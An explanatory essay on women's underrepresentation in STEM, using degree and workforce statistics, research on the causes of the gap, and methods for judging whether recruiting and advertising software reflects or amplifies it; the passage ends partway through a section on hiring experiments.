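# Women's underrepresentation in STEM, and whether automated systems reflect or amplify it

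## Women's share of STEM, and how to tell reflecting from amplifying

Women make up more than half of the world's university students, but only about a third of graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and a smaller share still of those who work in these subjects. Their share is lowest in the mathematics-heavy fields of computing, engineering, physics and mathematics itself. Women are often the majority in biology, and usually are in psychology and the health professions, which only some statisticians count as STEM.

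Software now plays a part in how people enter STEM fields. Advertising platforms use algorithms to choose who sees a job advertisement, recruiters find candidates through ranking software, and students ask chatbots what to study. Most of these systems learn from records of a world in which most engineers are men. They might reproduce that imbalance, exaggerate it, reduce it, or even reverse it. Researchers disagree about which happens. Part of the disagreement is about which baseline to use, so this section starts with women's share of STEM.

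### Degrees

Women made up 35% of STEM graduates worldwide between 2018 and 2023. *New UIS data show that the share of women in STEM graduates* (Montoya, 2024), published for UNESCO's statistics institute, reports this figure and finds no progress over ten years. But between 2010–11 and 2020–21, women's share rose from 21% to 31% in the Netherlands and from 39% to 49% in Morocco, while it fell by five points to 29% in Hungary and stayed at 20% in Chile. Women were at most a quarter of STEM graduates in 12 of 122 countries and the majority in nine, including Tunisia and Syria.

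The 35% averages three groups of subjects that have little in common. *Changing the equation* (Straza, 2024), a UNESCO brief on the G20 group of large economies, breaks the figure down for the 18 members with data. Women were 26% of graduates in engineering, manufacturing and construction, 29% in information and communication technology (ICT), and 55% in natural sciences, mathematics and statistics. That last group combines biology with physics, so its figure doesn't show women's share of physics graduates. None of the three groups includes health or psychology. The extreme case in Montoya's data is Saudi Arabia, where in 2019 women were 70% of graduates in the natural sciences and mathematics group and 4% in engineering.

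Women's 35% share somewhat understates the gap between women's and men's choices, because more women than men enter higher education. Straza (2025), in *Status and Trends of Women in Science*, reports that 46% of young women and 40% of young men do so within five years of leaving school. Montoya therefore also looks at each sex separately, and finds that 15% of young women who graduate do so in STEM, compared with 35% of young men. If equal numbers of women and men graduated and each sex kept choosing STEM at those rates, women would earn 30% of STEM degrees.

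American figures look much better when they cover a broad list of subjects. NGCP's *State of Girls and Women in STEM 2026* (2026), from a US network that promotes STEM to girls, reports that women earn half of all science and engineering degrees. The official US classification of "science and engineering" includes psychology and the social sciences. Women earn at least 77% of psychology degrees at every level, according to the National Science Board's *STEM Talent* (2026), a statistical report to the President and Congress. Men earn at least 72% of engineering degrees and at least 66% of computing degrees at every level. NGCP's breakdown puts women's share at 26% in engineering and 23% in computer science. In mathematics and statistics, women earn about 40% of bachelor's and master's degrees but 28% of doctorates.

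### Jobs

Women's share of STEM jobs depends even more on which occupations count as STEM. The National Science Board counted 36 million STEM workers in the United States in 2023, of whom 35% were women. Its total combines three kinds of occupation: science and engineering proper (27% of the total), such as engineers and software developers; "S&E-related" work (37%), which is largely health care and includes nurses, physicians and pharmacy technicians; and "middle-skill" technical work that needs no degree (36%), such as electricians, carpenters and farm managers. These percentages are enough to work out the headline figure under other definitions.

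| Occupations counted as STEM, US, 2023 | Women's share |
|---|---|
| S&E-related only | 65% |
| Science and engineering plus S&E-related | about 49% (calculated) |
| All three groups | 35% |
| Science and engineering only | 27% |
| Science and engineering plus middle-skill | about 18% (calculated) |
| Middle-skill only | 11% |

A writer can accurately report women's share of STEM as near parity or as less than one in five, depending on which figures they choose.

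Women's share in figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, also depends on the category used. In 2025 women were 52.5% of people working in "science and technology", which includes professional and technical jobs in the social sciences and humanities. They were 40.8% of scientists and engineers, according to The Brussels Times' *Women lead EU science workforce but are underrepresented as engineers* (2026), and 19.5% of ICT specialists, according to the Eurostat figures in Cyprus Mail's *ICT specialist employment in Cyprus dips gender gap persists* (2026). Women's share of scientists and engineers also varies by sector. In 2024 it was 45.0% in services and 22.4% in manufacturing, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Number of women working as scientists or engineers in EU is rising* (2026). The European Commission's *She Figures*, cited by Euronews (2026), put women at 44%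 of researchers in higher education and 45% in government, but 22% in business.

Most of these shares have risen a little. In the G20, women held 19% of STEM jobs in 2005 and 22% in 2021, at a time when they were 42% of all workers. Straza's brief describes this as no significant improvement. Over the same years, women's share rose from 19% to 23% in the European Union and fell from 18% to 14% in the African Union. In the United States, the number of women in STEM jobs grew from 9.4 million in 2011 to 12.3 million in 2021, and the number of men grew from 19.7 million to 22.6 million, according to official figures reported by Women of Color. These figures put women's share at 32% in 2011 and 35% in 2021, and it was still 35% in 2023. Worldwide, women made up 29.4% of researchers in 2012 and 31.1% in 2022, according to the UNESCO data in Down To Earth's *Women in science*.

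Computing is harder to sum up. Women's share of ICT specialists in the EU has risen by 3 percentage points since 2015, but Straza finds that their share of ICT professionals and technicians across the G20 has fallen since 2005. The findings cover different countries and years, so both can be true.

Headcounts are a poor guide to the gender gap in STEM. The number of women working as scientists and engineers in the EU grew by 54% between 2015 and 2025, from 5.3 to 8.2 million, but their share rose by only half a percentage point because the number of men also grew by about half. Reports of "rising numbers of women in science" are therefore often correct, but they can be correct even when the gap has hardly changed.

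In industry, at least, men hold a larger share of senior STEM posts than of STEM jobs overall. Straza cites LinkedIn data showing that women are a quarter of top executives outside STEM but a tenth within it. The pattern is less consistent in public science, where women lead 29% of national science academies but are only 16% of the members. They led 21% of the world's 200 top-ranked universities in 2022. Across 13 countries, women's share of research grant recipients rose from 29% in 2009 to 37% in 2022.

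Figures for jobs in artificial intelligence are newer and rougher. UNESCO put women at 26% of the data and AI workforce, according to Deccan Herald's *Women make for 35% STEM graduates globally; maths, gender stereotypes major reasons* (2025). NGCP gives 22% of AI roles worldwide, but the two counts may not cover the same jobs. The most recent data are from LinkedIn, cited in Bowman's opinion column *Are women missing out on tech jobs?* (2026). Women were slightly more than a quarter of new hires in AI jobs, while men held 74% of AI director posts and 80% of posts as head of AI. On these figures, women's share of AI jobs looks similar to their share in the rest of computing and engineering, and perhaps slightly higher than in European ICT.

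### Reflecting, amplifying, weakening, reversing

Suppose women make up 25% of a field, and a piece of software picks people from that field for a recruiter to consider. The 25% is the baseline, the real-world share against which to compare the software's output. If 25% of the picks are women, the software reflects the gap. If 15% are women, it amplifies the gap, because the output leans further towards men than the field does. If 35% are women, it weakens the gap, because the output still leans towards men, but less than the field does. If 60% are women, it reverses the gap, because women are the majority in the output.

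Suppose the field contains 250 women and 750 men, and the software picks 100 of them. The selection-rate ratio is the rate at which it picks women divided by the rate at which it picks men, so 1 means equal rates.

| Women among the 100 picked | Rate for women | Rate for men | Selection-rate ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10% | 10% | 1.0 | reflects |
| 15 | 6% | 11.3% | 0.53 | amplifies |
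| 35 | 14% | 8.7% | 1.6 | weakens |
| 60 | 24% | 5.3% | 4.5 | reverses |

The 35% row causes a lot of confusion. A woman in this field is 1.6 times as likely as a man to be on the list, yet almost two-thirds of the list is men. One commentator can call the software biased in favour of women while another calls the same list of a hundred people male-dominated. With a baseline of 25%, the majority reverses only when women are picked at more than three times the rate of men.

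The share of women in a sample will almost never match the baseline exactly, so sample size matters too. A blind draw of 20 names from this field would include 3 or fewer women (15% or less) more than a fifth of the time. A blind draw of 100 names would include 15 or fewer women only about 1% of the time. A recruiter who has looked at only one short list therefore cannot tell amplification from luck.

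"Reproduce" is a different sort of word from the other four. A system reproduces a gap when its output helps to keep the gap in being, and a system that merely reflects the gap can do that. Imagine a careers site that shows girls a picture of engineering that is accurately 25% female, and imagine that some of them turn away because of it. The site has amplified nothing on the day, but it has helped to keep the next generation of engineers at 25%. Whether anything like this occurs is a question about how people behave after they see the output, and no amount of counting the output will settle it. (If their behaviour then becomes the system's training data, the result is a feedback loop.)

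Writers often fail to separate the claim that AI reflects inequality from the claim that it amplifies it. Seo and Chung, in *When AI Met Gender*, a report from King's College London, argue that without deliberate intervention AI is likely to "reproduce and deepen existing inequalities". One of these claims could easily be right and the other wrong. Showing that AI reproduces inequalities requires evidence that its output influences people. Showing that it deepens them requires evidence either that the output is more lopsided than a stated baseline or that the output caused the real gap to grow.

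### Which baseline?

All four verdicts depend on which baseline someone chooses. Suppose women make up 30% of a software system's output in a field where they are 25% of the workforce and 35% of recent graduates. The same output weakens the gap when compared with the workforce but amplifies it when compared with recent graduates.

Whether a tool amplifies the gap can depend on the baseline. Women were 19.5% of the EU's ICT specialists in 2025. They made up a smaller share, 16.6%, of employed people with an ICT education, according to Eurostat data in The Brussels Times' *ICT education sees EU progress in quantity but declines in equality*. Some women evidently enter ICT work from other degrees. A recruiting tool that produced lists with 18% women would amplify the gap measured against the first figure and reduce it measured against the second, so an auditor who picked the baseline after seeing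 the result could report either conclusion.

The best way to choose a baseline is to start from the system's purpose. Someone who searches for images of an "engineer" presumably wants to see engineers, so women's share of current engineers is a reasonable baseline. For software that ranks candidates, the natural baseline is women's share of the qualified candidates it had to choose from, whatever women's share of the profession.

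"Ad delivery" is the platform's choice of who sees an advertisement within the audience the advertiser requested. If that audience is half women but women are 40% of those who see an ad for an engineering job, the platform has introduced a skew, which is a difference between the sexes in who is shown something, whatever the cause. The same delivery would count as narrowing the gap if it were compared with an engineering workforce that is 25% women.

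Career advice has no obvious baseline. The workforce includes people who chose their subject forty years ago, under conditions that a seventeen-year-old today does not face. Recent graduates are a closer match, but earlier advice has already influenced their choices. Perhaps the best comparison is with students of the other sex who have the same marks and interests, though this assumes that the interests themselves need no explanation, which is disputed in the debate over the causes of the gap.

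In the LinkedIn figures on AI jobs, men hold 80% of technical jobs, which leaves women 20%, and women are slightly more than a quarter of new AI hires. If the two numbers cover comparable jobs, the new hires are *less* male than the existing technical staff. Bowman quotes the news site Axios as concluding from these figures that the AI boom is "widening the divide". That could still be true if, for example, AI jobs are replacing work in which women had a larger share, or if the new jobs pay far more than the old ones. But that conclusion would rest on a different comparison, which needs to be stated.

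### What a name-swap test can establish

Many studies of hiring software need no baseline because they give the system two copies of the same CV, identical except that one has a woman's name and the other a man's. If the scores differ consistently over many CVs, the name caused the difference. Since the names were chosen to signal gender, the researcher concludes that the system's output depends on gender. Names can also suggest age, class or ethnicity, so a careful tester uses many of them. This test provides strong evidence that counting the output can't provide, because a list with few women might come from a biased system or from a pool with few women in it, and swapping the names rules out the second explanation.

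A name-swap test does not show whether the system's output in real use is more lopsided than any baseline. Each CV appears once under a woman's name and once under a man's, so women make up half the pool, which is not the case for any real engineering vacancy.

A conversion is possible if one is willing to assume that the women and men who really apply are equally strong, and that the ratio from the test carries over. Call the selection-rate ratio *r* and women's share of the real applicants *b*. Women's share of those selected is then

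*r* × *b* / (*r* × *b* + 1 − *b*).

If the system in the test chose the woman's copy 52% of the time and the man's 48%, *r* is 52/48, or about 1.08. With applicants who are 25% women, the shortlist would be about 26.5% women. A journalist could truthfully report that the software prefers women, even though almost three-quarters of the people it shortlisted were men.

A program can fail the name-swapping test and still narrow the gap, or pass and amplify it. The second case is more troubling because a vendor may offer a pass as proof of fairness. Straza cites a 2022 survey by STEM Returners, which runs schemes for people returning to technical work, in which 47% of British women in STEM had interrupted their careers, compared with 17% of men. Suppose a screening program ignores names and sex but rejects every CV with a career break. Swapping the names would never change its decisions. If the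 250 women and 750 men from the earlier example applied, with breaks at the survey's rates, about 132 women and 622 men would get through. Women would fall from 25% of the applicants to 17.5% of those selected, with a selection-rate ratio of 0.64.

The career break here is a proxy, meaning information that correlates with gender and can stand in for it. Browsing history can also be a proxy. A name-swap test holds proxies fixed, so it isolates the effect of the name but misses the effects of the proxies. An auditor needs one test to find out whether a system treats a woman differently for being a woman, and another to find out how it affects the proportion of women.

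### Should a system match the world or correct it?

Whether it is acceptable for a system to merely reflect existing inequalities is disputed. *Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?* (Urchs, Thurner and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard terms for this dispute, which it takes from a 2021 work by Wachter and colleagues. An approach to fairness is *bias-preserving* if it requires a system to match the real world as accurately as possible and add no new distortion. It is *bias-transforming* if it requires the system to counteract existing inequalities. These approaches correspond to what lawyers call formal and substantive equality, respectively.

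Both sides can appeal to Aristotle's rule that fairness means treating equals equally and unequals unequally, but they disagree about who counts as equal. Urchs and colleagues give the example of a bank that decides on loans by income. A bias-preserving bank treats two applicants with different incomes as unequal. But if part of the difference is due to a gender pay gap for which the woman is not responsible, a society might want the bank to compare the applicants using the income she would have had without the gap. The bank would then base its decisions on data from a fictitious world that people have agreed to prefer to the real one.

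Urchs and colleagues choose the bias-preserving standard, mainly for a practical reason. Correcting the world requires a description of the corrected world, and people in different cultures and political traditions will not agree on one. Even if they did, nobody could measure it, because no dataset of it exists, whereas the real world can be measured. Urchs and colleagues also point to a drawback of correction that Corbett-Davies and colleagues worked out in 2017. Imposing the common statistical definitions of fairness typically means setting a different cut-off for each group, which can make decisions less accurate and conflict with the principle of treating individuals alike. For example, a man could reasonably object if he missed a shortlist with a score that would have put a woman on it.

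The opposing argument is that the data may already be biased, and many common fairness measures compare a system's decisions with those data. One of them, equalised odds, requires a system to have the same error rates for women as for men, where an error is a disagreement with the recorded outcome. Suppose that an employer has 100 women and 100 men, that half of each group are in fact good at the job, and that past managers rated 50 of the men as good but only 40 of the women. Software that recommends exactly the people the managers rated as good satisfies equalised odds perfectly, because it agrees with the record every time for both sexes. Yet it recommends 50 men and 40 women, and misses the same ten good women the managers overlooked. On the bias-transforming view, this is the normal situation in a field with a history of discrimination, and a standard that cannot detect it is inadequate.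 Correction is also workable in practice, since LinkedIn has run a re-ranking system in its recruiter search that enforces minimum levels of representation.

How persuasive this is depends a good deal on what caused the baseline. If women are 25% of a field because employers turned qualified women away, matching that share continues the injustice. But if fewer women wanted the work, correcting the number means overriding what people chose. Most fields probably have some of both, in proportions that are hard to establish.

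The practical argument for preserving bias is also weaker than it looks, because someone has to choose what counts as "the world as it is". Urchs and colleagues faced this problem when they compared how visible female and male professors at German universities are online. They found no overt discrimination by the algorithms, but male professors were associated with more Google results. That difference could be a distortion by the search engine or an accurate reflection of a web that contains more pages about men. They attribute it to a mixture of the platforms' algorithms, the universities' curation and the professors' own self-presentation. An auditor who takes the existing web as the baseline would pass a search engine that mirrors it, but might not if the baseline were the professors' actual work.

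The choice between a workforce baseline and a graduate baseline is similar. If women are 35% of a field's graduates but only 25% of its workers, an employer whose software aims at 35% women is matching a real, measurable number. The employer is also correcting for whatever happened to women between graduation and now, but not for whatever happened before graduation.

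## Where the gap begins: French school tests and comparisons between countries

French boys and girls start primary school with almost the same mathematics scores, but a year later the boys are ahead. Every first-grader in France takes the same national tests, and *Rapid emergence of a maths gender gap in first grade* (Martinot, Colnet and colleagues, 2025) analyses the results of 2,653,082 children who started between 2018 and 2021. Each child took the tests on entering first grade at about age six, again four months later, and at the start of second grade.

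The table gives the gap as Cohen's *d*, which is the boys' average minus the girls' average, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). A positive number means boys scored higher on average.

| Year of entry | At entry | After 4 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 2019 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 2020 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
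| 2021 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

A *d* of 0.22 is small. If you picked one boy and one girl at random, the boy would have the higher score about 56% of the time. But the top of the range looks different. After a year there were 2.33 boys for every girl among the best 5% in the 2018 group. The shift in the average would produce a ratio of only about 1.6 if scores followed a bell curve, so some of the imbalance must come from boys' scores being more spread out. (Boys were already over-represented among both the best and the worst at school entry.)

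The gap opened in every region, in private, public, religious and Montessori schools, and in families of every type. It was somewhat larger among children from well-off families (0.32) than among those from poorer ones (0.26). It was larger still when both parents had scientific jobs (0.35), so having scientists in the family did not appear to protect girls from falling behind.

### Why Martinot and colleagues point to schooling

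Children who have been at school for longer are also older, so the gap could come from age. A French rule helps to separate the effects of age and schooling. Children start first grade in the calendar year in which they turn six, so a child born in late December starts a year before one born a few days later in January. When the December child takes the second-grade tests, the January child is taking the school-entry tests. Martinot and colleagues found a large gap between boys and girls who had completed the extra year of school, and little or none among children of almost the same age who had not. Among children with equal schooling, the gap was if anything slightly smaller for the older ones.

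The pandemic allowed a second check, because children who entered school in 2019 lost at least 52 days of school between their second and third tests. Over that period the gap grew by 0.11 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for children who had entered a year earlier. Girls' lead in language, which already existed at school entry, showed no such change.

Differences that existed before school don't explain the result either. Martinot and colleagues matched boys with girls who had nearly identical entry scores on every mathematics test, and similar language scores, ages and family backgrounds. The matched children's mathematics scores still diverged. Harder tests explain little of the gap's growth over the year, since allowing for difficulty reduced it only from 0.194 to 0.179.

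Researchers don't know what it is about school that causes the gap. Elizabeth Spelke, a co-author of the paper, said as much to the Harvard Gazette (2025), although its article suggests that it is time to shelve explanations based on "biology or bias". The paper is more cautious. It says that boys might have a latent advantage that appears only when formal teaching begins, or that girls might be more anxious about competitive tests. It also lists teachers' and parents' stereotypes as a possible cause. The data are descriptive and come from one country, so they can't establish which of these explanations is right.

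The French tests also don't measure career choices, because the children were still in primary school. Girls make up 30% of the top 5% of these second-graders, which is close to women's share of engineering students in many countries. This similarity is weak evidence that early scores explain the gap in engineering, because engineering schools recruit from a wider range of students, and do so a decade later. Biology also needs able students, and women are often the majority there.

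### What fifteen-year-olds could study and what they do study

Tests at 15 come closer to when students choose a degree. In *The Gender-Equality Paradox in Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics Education*, Stoet and Geary (2018) used 2015 results from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, for 472,242 students in 67 countries and regions. Girls did as well as or better than boys in science in two-thirds of those countries and regions.

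Stoet and Geary then estimated that women would make up 49% of STEM graduates if students chose STEM on ability alone. The share would fall to 41% if students also needed at least a middling level of interest, enjoyment and confidence in science, and to 34% if mathematics or science also had to be their best subject. The actual share, by their measure, was 28%.

Ability accounts for almost none of the gap here, attitudes for about 8 points, relative strengths for 7, and other factors for the remaining 6. These numbers are rough. "Ability" included good reading as well as good mathematics and science, which probably raised the girls' figure. Attitudes and strengths overlap, so accounting for them in the other order would divide the points differently.

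### The gender-equality paradox

The better-known part of Stoet and Geary's paper compares countries. They measured equality with the Global Gender Gap Index (GGGI), a World Economic Forum score that combines 14 indicators such as earnings, life expectancy and seats in parliament. Across 50 countries, women were less likely to take STEM degrees where the score was higher. The rank correlation was −0.47, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly opposite. Finland, Norway and Sweden had high equality scores and wide STEM gaps.

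Stoet and Geary suggest that women in secure, prosperous countries are freer to follow their interests and strengths, while in poorer countries a well-paid technical job is attractive to women whatever their interests. They tested this using life satisfaction as a stand-in for security. It accounted for 35% of the link, but the confidence interval ran from 6% to 95%, so the size of its role is very uncertain.

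The paper had an error in its labels. It described its figures as the percentage of women among STEM graduates, and gave 40.7% for Algeria. UNESCO's data put the Algerian figure at 53.6%. BuzzFeed News' *A Controversial Study Claimed To Explain Why Women Don't Go Into Science* explains where the lower number came from. Of Algerian women who graduated, 26.66% did so in STEM (call this *a*), and of Algerian men, 38.89% did (call this *b*). Stoet and Geary had calculated

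*a* / (*a* + *b*) = 26.66 / 65.55 = 40.7%.

This is the share of STEM degrees that women would earn if equal numbers of women and men graduated. In December 2019 the journal published a 1,113-word correction. Its editors decided against a retraction because they did not think the corrected article was "fundamentally in error".

The formula is useful for studying what students choose, but not for measuring who is available to hire. In *The Gender-Equality Paradox Is Part of a Bigger Phenomenon*, their reply to critics, Stoet and Geary argue that one has to adjust for how many women and men attend college. Most STEM graduates in Algeria are women, but women are 62.7% of all graduates there, so a female graduate is less likely than a male graduate to have a STEM degree.

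But the paradox also depends on how one measures equality. Richardson and colleagues (2020) used women's actual share of STEM graduates instead of Stoet and Geary's formula, and replaced the GGGI with the Basic Index of Gender Inequality, which Stoet and Geary had themselves proposed. Across 77 countries, the correlation was −0.075, indistinguishable from zero. When they kept the formula and changed only the index, the correlation was 0.27 across 75 countries. Because the new index measures inequality rather than equality, this positive correlation points the same way as the original finding, but it is weaker. The two indices measure different things, so these results don't cleanly refute the paradox, but they do show that nobody should state it as a general fact about equality.

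Later critics questioned the comparison itself, because countries such as Sweden and Iran differ in far more than gender equality. In *Simpson's gender-equality paradox*, Berggren and Bergh (2025) re-examined several published datasets, on personality and other traits as well as STEM, while allowing for differences between seven cultural regions. According to *The gender equality paradox that wasn't*, an Asterisk essay on this research, the link between equality and wider gender gaps stopped being statistically significant in six datasets and changed direction in another. Cold weather predicted wide gender gaps about as well as equality did, because Western countries tend to have both. In Uppsala University's *Western standards behind the gender-equality paradox* (2025), Berggren says there is "no strong evidence" that more equality brings out underlying differences.

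Ilmarinen and Lönnqvist (2024) also showed, in *Deconstructing the gender-equality paradox*, that very different patterns can produce the same difference between men's and women's averages. The studies subtract women's average from men's in each country and correlate the result with equality, so they miss these patterns. Asterisk reports that after correcting for this and related faults, they found earlier studies had overstated the paradox by about 60% on average.

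Tracking the same countries over time is a better test, because each country is compared with itself. The essay describes research that found boys' and girls' career aspirations in European countries grew more alike as equality rose between 2006 and 2018. This is the opposite of what the freedom-to-choose account predicts, though the research looked at aspirations rather than degrees.

It remains true that a group of rich Western countries have high equality scores and unusually wide gaps. Breda, Jouini and colleagues (*Gender stereotypes can explain the gender-equality paradox*, 2020) think stereotypes are the reason. They used the attitudes to mathematics of 300,000 15-year-olds in 64 countries to measure how strongly each country's students associate mathematics with men. The association was stronger in richer and more equal countries. According to Dauphine-PSL's *Gender stereotypes can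 explain the gender equality paradox*, from the researchers' own institution, the link between a country's development and women's underrepresentation disappears after controlling for the stereotype, but the link between the stereotype and underrepresentation remains after controlling for development. Breda and colleagues suggest that equal rights reshape gender norms without abolishing them, so that people stop ranking men above women but come to think of the two as suited to different things.

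This may be circular, because teenagers who see few women in mathematics may conclude that mathematics is for men, in which case the gap explains the stereotype. Napp (2023), in *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries*, measured stereotypes in language instead of relying on teenagers' answers. A rise of one standard deviation in the gender gap index went with stereotypes that were 0.3 standard deviations stronger. But people write about the world they see, so it is still unclear which causes which. Both studies also compare countries, so they are as open to Berggren and Bergh's criticism as Stoet and Geary's study was.

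### Interests, reading and family

Data on individuals are better evidence about causes than rankings of countries are. One of the largest psychological differences between the sexes is that men, on average, prefer working with things and women prefer working with people. *Men and Things, Women and People*, a 2009 meta-analysis by Su, Rounds and Armstrong, put the difference at *d* = 0.93, using questionnaires from about half a million people. With a difference that large, a randomly chosen man has a stronger preference for things than a randomly chosen woman about 74% of the time. The difference also fits the pattern across fields, with many women in health and biology and few in engineering.

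Differences in interests explain the pattern across countries much less well. *Chapter 3 Methods*, part of an online re-analysis of the paradox, reports that women were 54% of computing graduates in Algeria and 24% in the United States in 2016. A fixed difference in interests cannot produce both numbers. Stoet and Geary argue that economic need overrides interest in poorer countries. That may be right, but it means that interest is one consideration among several, and that women's share can change a lot without interests changing.

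Scientific American's *Countries with Less Gender Equity Have More Women in STEM* argues that Western women are not freely expressing a lack of interest, because the discrimination they perceive in a major is the best predictor of whether they choose it, ahead of how mathematical or scientific it is. Someone who attributes the gap to interests can fairly reply that "mathematical" is not the same as "about things", and that a preference can be sincere whatever formed it.

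**Reading** is the second explanation. In Stoet and Geary's data, reading was the best subject for 51% of girls and 20% of boys, while mathematics was the best subject for 25% of girls and 42% of boys. A girl may therefore be better at mathematics than a male classmate and still choose law because she is even better at reading. Teachers often advise students to build on their strengths, so this can happen without prejudice or any dislike of mathematics.

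The reading account doesn't easily explain why many girls whose best subject is mathematics or science don't take STEM degrees either. Stoet and Geary found that this shortfall was larger in more equal countries (a correlation of 0.41). The French results add another difficulty, since boys and girls with the same language scores still diverged in mathematics. This objection is weaker than it looks. The French study is about what produces a difference in scores at six, while the reading account is about what students do with their scores at 16 or 18, so the account could be right about those later choices even if it doesn't explain the early gap.

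The third explanation is family demands. On this account, interruptions damage technical careers, and women interrupt theirs more often, as the STEM Returners survey found in Britain. But a study of American graduates that Sassler describes in Lab Manager's *Being More Like Men Does Not Help Women in STEM Careers* found a gap before most families begin. Within two years of finishing a STEM degree, 53% of the men and 41% of the women had a STEM job. Women who planned to marry late and have few children were no more likely to have one than women who expected to marry young and have at least two. Medicine also counts against this explanation, because it demands long hours too and has many women.

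Two years is early, however, and people's plans at 22 are a poor guide to how they will divide childcare at 35. Family demands probably affect who leaves STEM more than who enters it. They would explain little of the gap in degrees unless girls were already anticipating them at school.

### The Emory experiments

Psychologists at Emory University tested whether women avoid some fields simply because there are few women in them. In *Gender representation begets gender representation*, Lourenco, Novick and colleagues (2026) ran four online studies with 1,680 American adults. They also tested two other explanations, beliefs about brilliance and the culture of a field.

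The first study, with 96 participants, found that people know which occupations have more women. The participants' average guesses of women's share of 60 occupations had a correlation of 0.89 with the real shares.

The other three used invented job advertisements. Some participants read one that asked for brilliance ("natural intelligence") and others read one that asked for dedication ("strong work ethic"). They then rated their interest in the job and how much they would feel they belonged. In the second study, 194 participants also guessed the workforce's sex ratio, and those who guessed that there were more women were more interested in the job.

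In the third study, with 399 participants, the advertisement said that either 75% of employees were men or 75% were women. Women were much more interested in the job when most employees were women, while men's interest hardly changed. The difference for women was about 0.8 standard deviations, estimated from the published test statistics.

The fourth study had 991 participants and tested ratios of 60:40, 75:25 and 90:10. Women again preferred the mostly female workplace at 75:25 and 90:10, but had no preference at 60:40. Men preferred a mostly male workplace only at 75:25. This was the only one of the four studies that Lourenco and colleagues preregistered, meaning they published their planned analysis before collecting the data.

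Academics in physics and philosophy are more likely than those in psychology and education to think that success takes innate talent, or brilliance, and women earn fewer of the doctorates in physics and philosophy. The experiments support a causal link. In the fourth study, women preferred the "dedication" advertisement by about half a standard deviation (calculated from the test statistic), while men had no clear preference. But the third study suggests that rewording has limits. Women expected to belong more in a mostly female workplace seeking brilliance than in a mostly male one seeking dedication, and the wording made no difference to their expected belonging in the mostly male workplace. Lourenco and colleagues conclude that changing beliefs about brilliance may not be enough without more women. They may understate the effect of the wording, which still affected women's *interest* in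 the fourth study after the researchers controlled for other features of the workplace.

Participants also rated whether the job sounded like a "masculinity contest", where one person's gain is another's loss. In the second study, each extra standard deviation in this rating was associated with a sense of belonging 0.40 standard deviations lower. In the first study, however, men's sense of belonging fell about as much as women's, and a culture that puts off both sexes equally doesn't produce a gap. The researchers argue that women have more to lose in such workplaces and see a male majority as a warning of that culture. This is plausible, but these experiments don't establish it.

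In the third study, once Lourenco and colleagues controlled for culture and for how similar participants felt to the people who held the job, women and men no longer differed in how the gender ratio affected their interest. Women may therefore be using the ratio to guess whether someone like them would fit in, rather than wanting female colleagues for their own sake.

These results may not hold outside the laboratory, because nobody was applying for a real job and real advertisements rarely state a sex ratio. The interest questions agreed well with each other, but the two questions about belonging did not. Their reliability was between 0.31 and 0.43 in the three advertisement studies, and researchers usually want about 0.7. Lourenco told Emory News' *Gender representation key to women's job interest, study suggests* (2026) that representation is "perhaps a primary reason" women decide whether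 to enter an occupation, but experiments with hypothetical advertisements can't support a claim about how women really decide.

Other studies have similar findings about women but conflicting findings about men. *What Workplace Composition Are Job Candidates Looking For?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) reports a survey experiment by a New York Fed economist in which women preferred jobs where at least half of their coworkers would be women, as did young single men. *How men's responses to gender-atypical jobs entrench occupational segregation* (Suh, 2024) reports six studies with 4,914 participants, which found that men avoid occupations stereotyped as feminine more than women avoid those stereotyped as masculine. Both findings could be right, since a man might be happy with female colleagues and still not want to be a nurse. If so, men who rule out nursing and teaching have to choose other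 occupations, and some will choose STEM.

If women do prefer fields with more women, an existing gap helps to sustain itself, but how much depends on the strength of the preference. Suppose a field is 25% women and equal numbers of women and men are qualified to enter. If the preference makes women half as likely as men to apply, a third of new entrants will be women and the field will slowly become more balanced. If it makes them a third as likely, a quarter of new entrants will be women and the field will stay at 25%. The 60:40 result suggests that the effect fades as women approach 40% of a field. If so, the preference would matter a great deal in engineering and computing, but very little in US mathematics, where women already earn about 40% of the bachelor's degrees.

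### Preferences, barriers and the data they leave

Software that learns from job applications has a record of who applied and no record of why. Knowledge at Wharton describes research on 700,000 applications to an online marketplace for freelancers. Women whom employers rejected for IT and programming work were less likely to apply again than rejected men. In writing and translation, rejected women and men behaved alike. A recommender system trained on those applications would learn that women are less interested in programming, when part of what it had learned was how women respond to being turned down. (Whether employers turn women down unfairly is a separate question.)

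If interests explain most of the gap, a system that shows engineering jobs to women a quarter of the time is mostly passing on preferences. It can still serve a woman who likes machines or a man who would rather teach badly, because it treats them as the average woman or man. If the reading account is right, a system that recommends each student's best subject will steer many girls who are good at mathematics toward other subjects, even if it doesn't use their sex. Whether that passes on a preference depends on whether the girls would have made the same choice themselves, and on what happened in their first year of school.

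According to the brilliance, stereotype and culture explanations, the same 25% is partly the result of barriers. Some of the missing women would have applied if the advertisement had been worded differently, or if they had expected to fit in the field. Family demands could reflect a choice or a barrier. A woman who leaves engineering to raise children may have wanted to, or her employer may have refused her part-time work, and her employment record would look the same in both cases.

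The Emory result is the hardest to classify, because the gap itself partly creates the preference it describes. A recruitment page that accurately states "25% women" could put off women who would have applied at 40%, and they would then look uninterested in the application data.

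## Experiments on hiring women in science

A woman who studies science, enjoys it and applies for a job in it can still lose out if employers prefer men. Researchers test for such a preference by giving professors or employers the same application under a man's or a woman's name. Two well-known American experiments of this kind, published in the same journal three years apart, had opposite results, with science professors favouring the man in one and professors favouring the woman by two to one in the other.

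### A laboratory manager named John or Jennifer

Moss-Racusin, Dovidio and colleagues (2012), in *Science faculty's subtle gender biases favor male students*, asked 127 biology, chemistry and physics professors at six research universities to rate a student who had applied to manage a laboratory. Sixty-three read an application from "John" and 64 read the same application from "Jennifer". The professors believed the student was real and would receive their ratings as feedback.

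| Average rating | John | Jennifer | *d* (positive favours John) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence (1–7) | 4.0 | 3.3 | 0.71 |
| Willingness to hire (1–7) | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.75 |
| Willingness to mentor (1–7) | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.67 |
| Starting salary | $30,238 | $26,508 | 0.60 |

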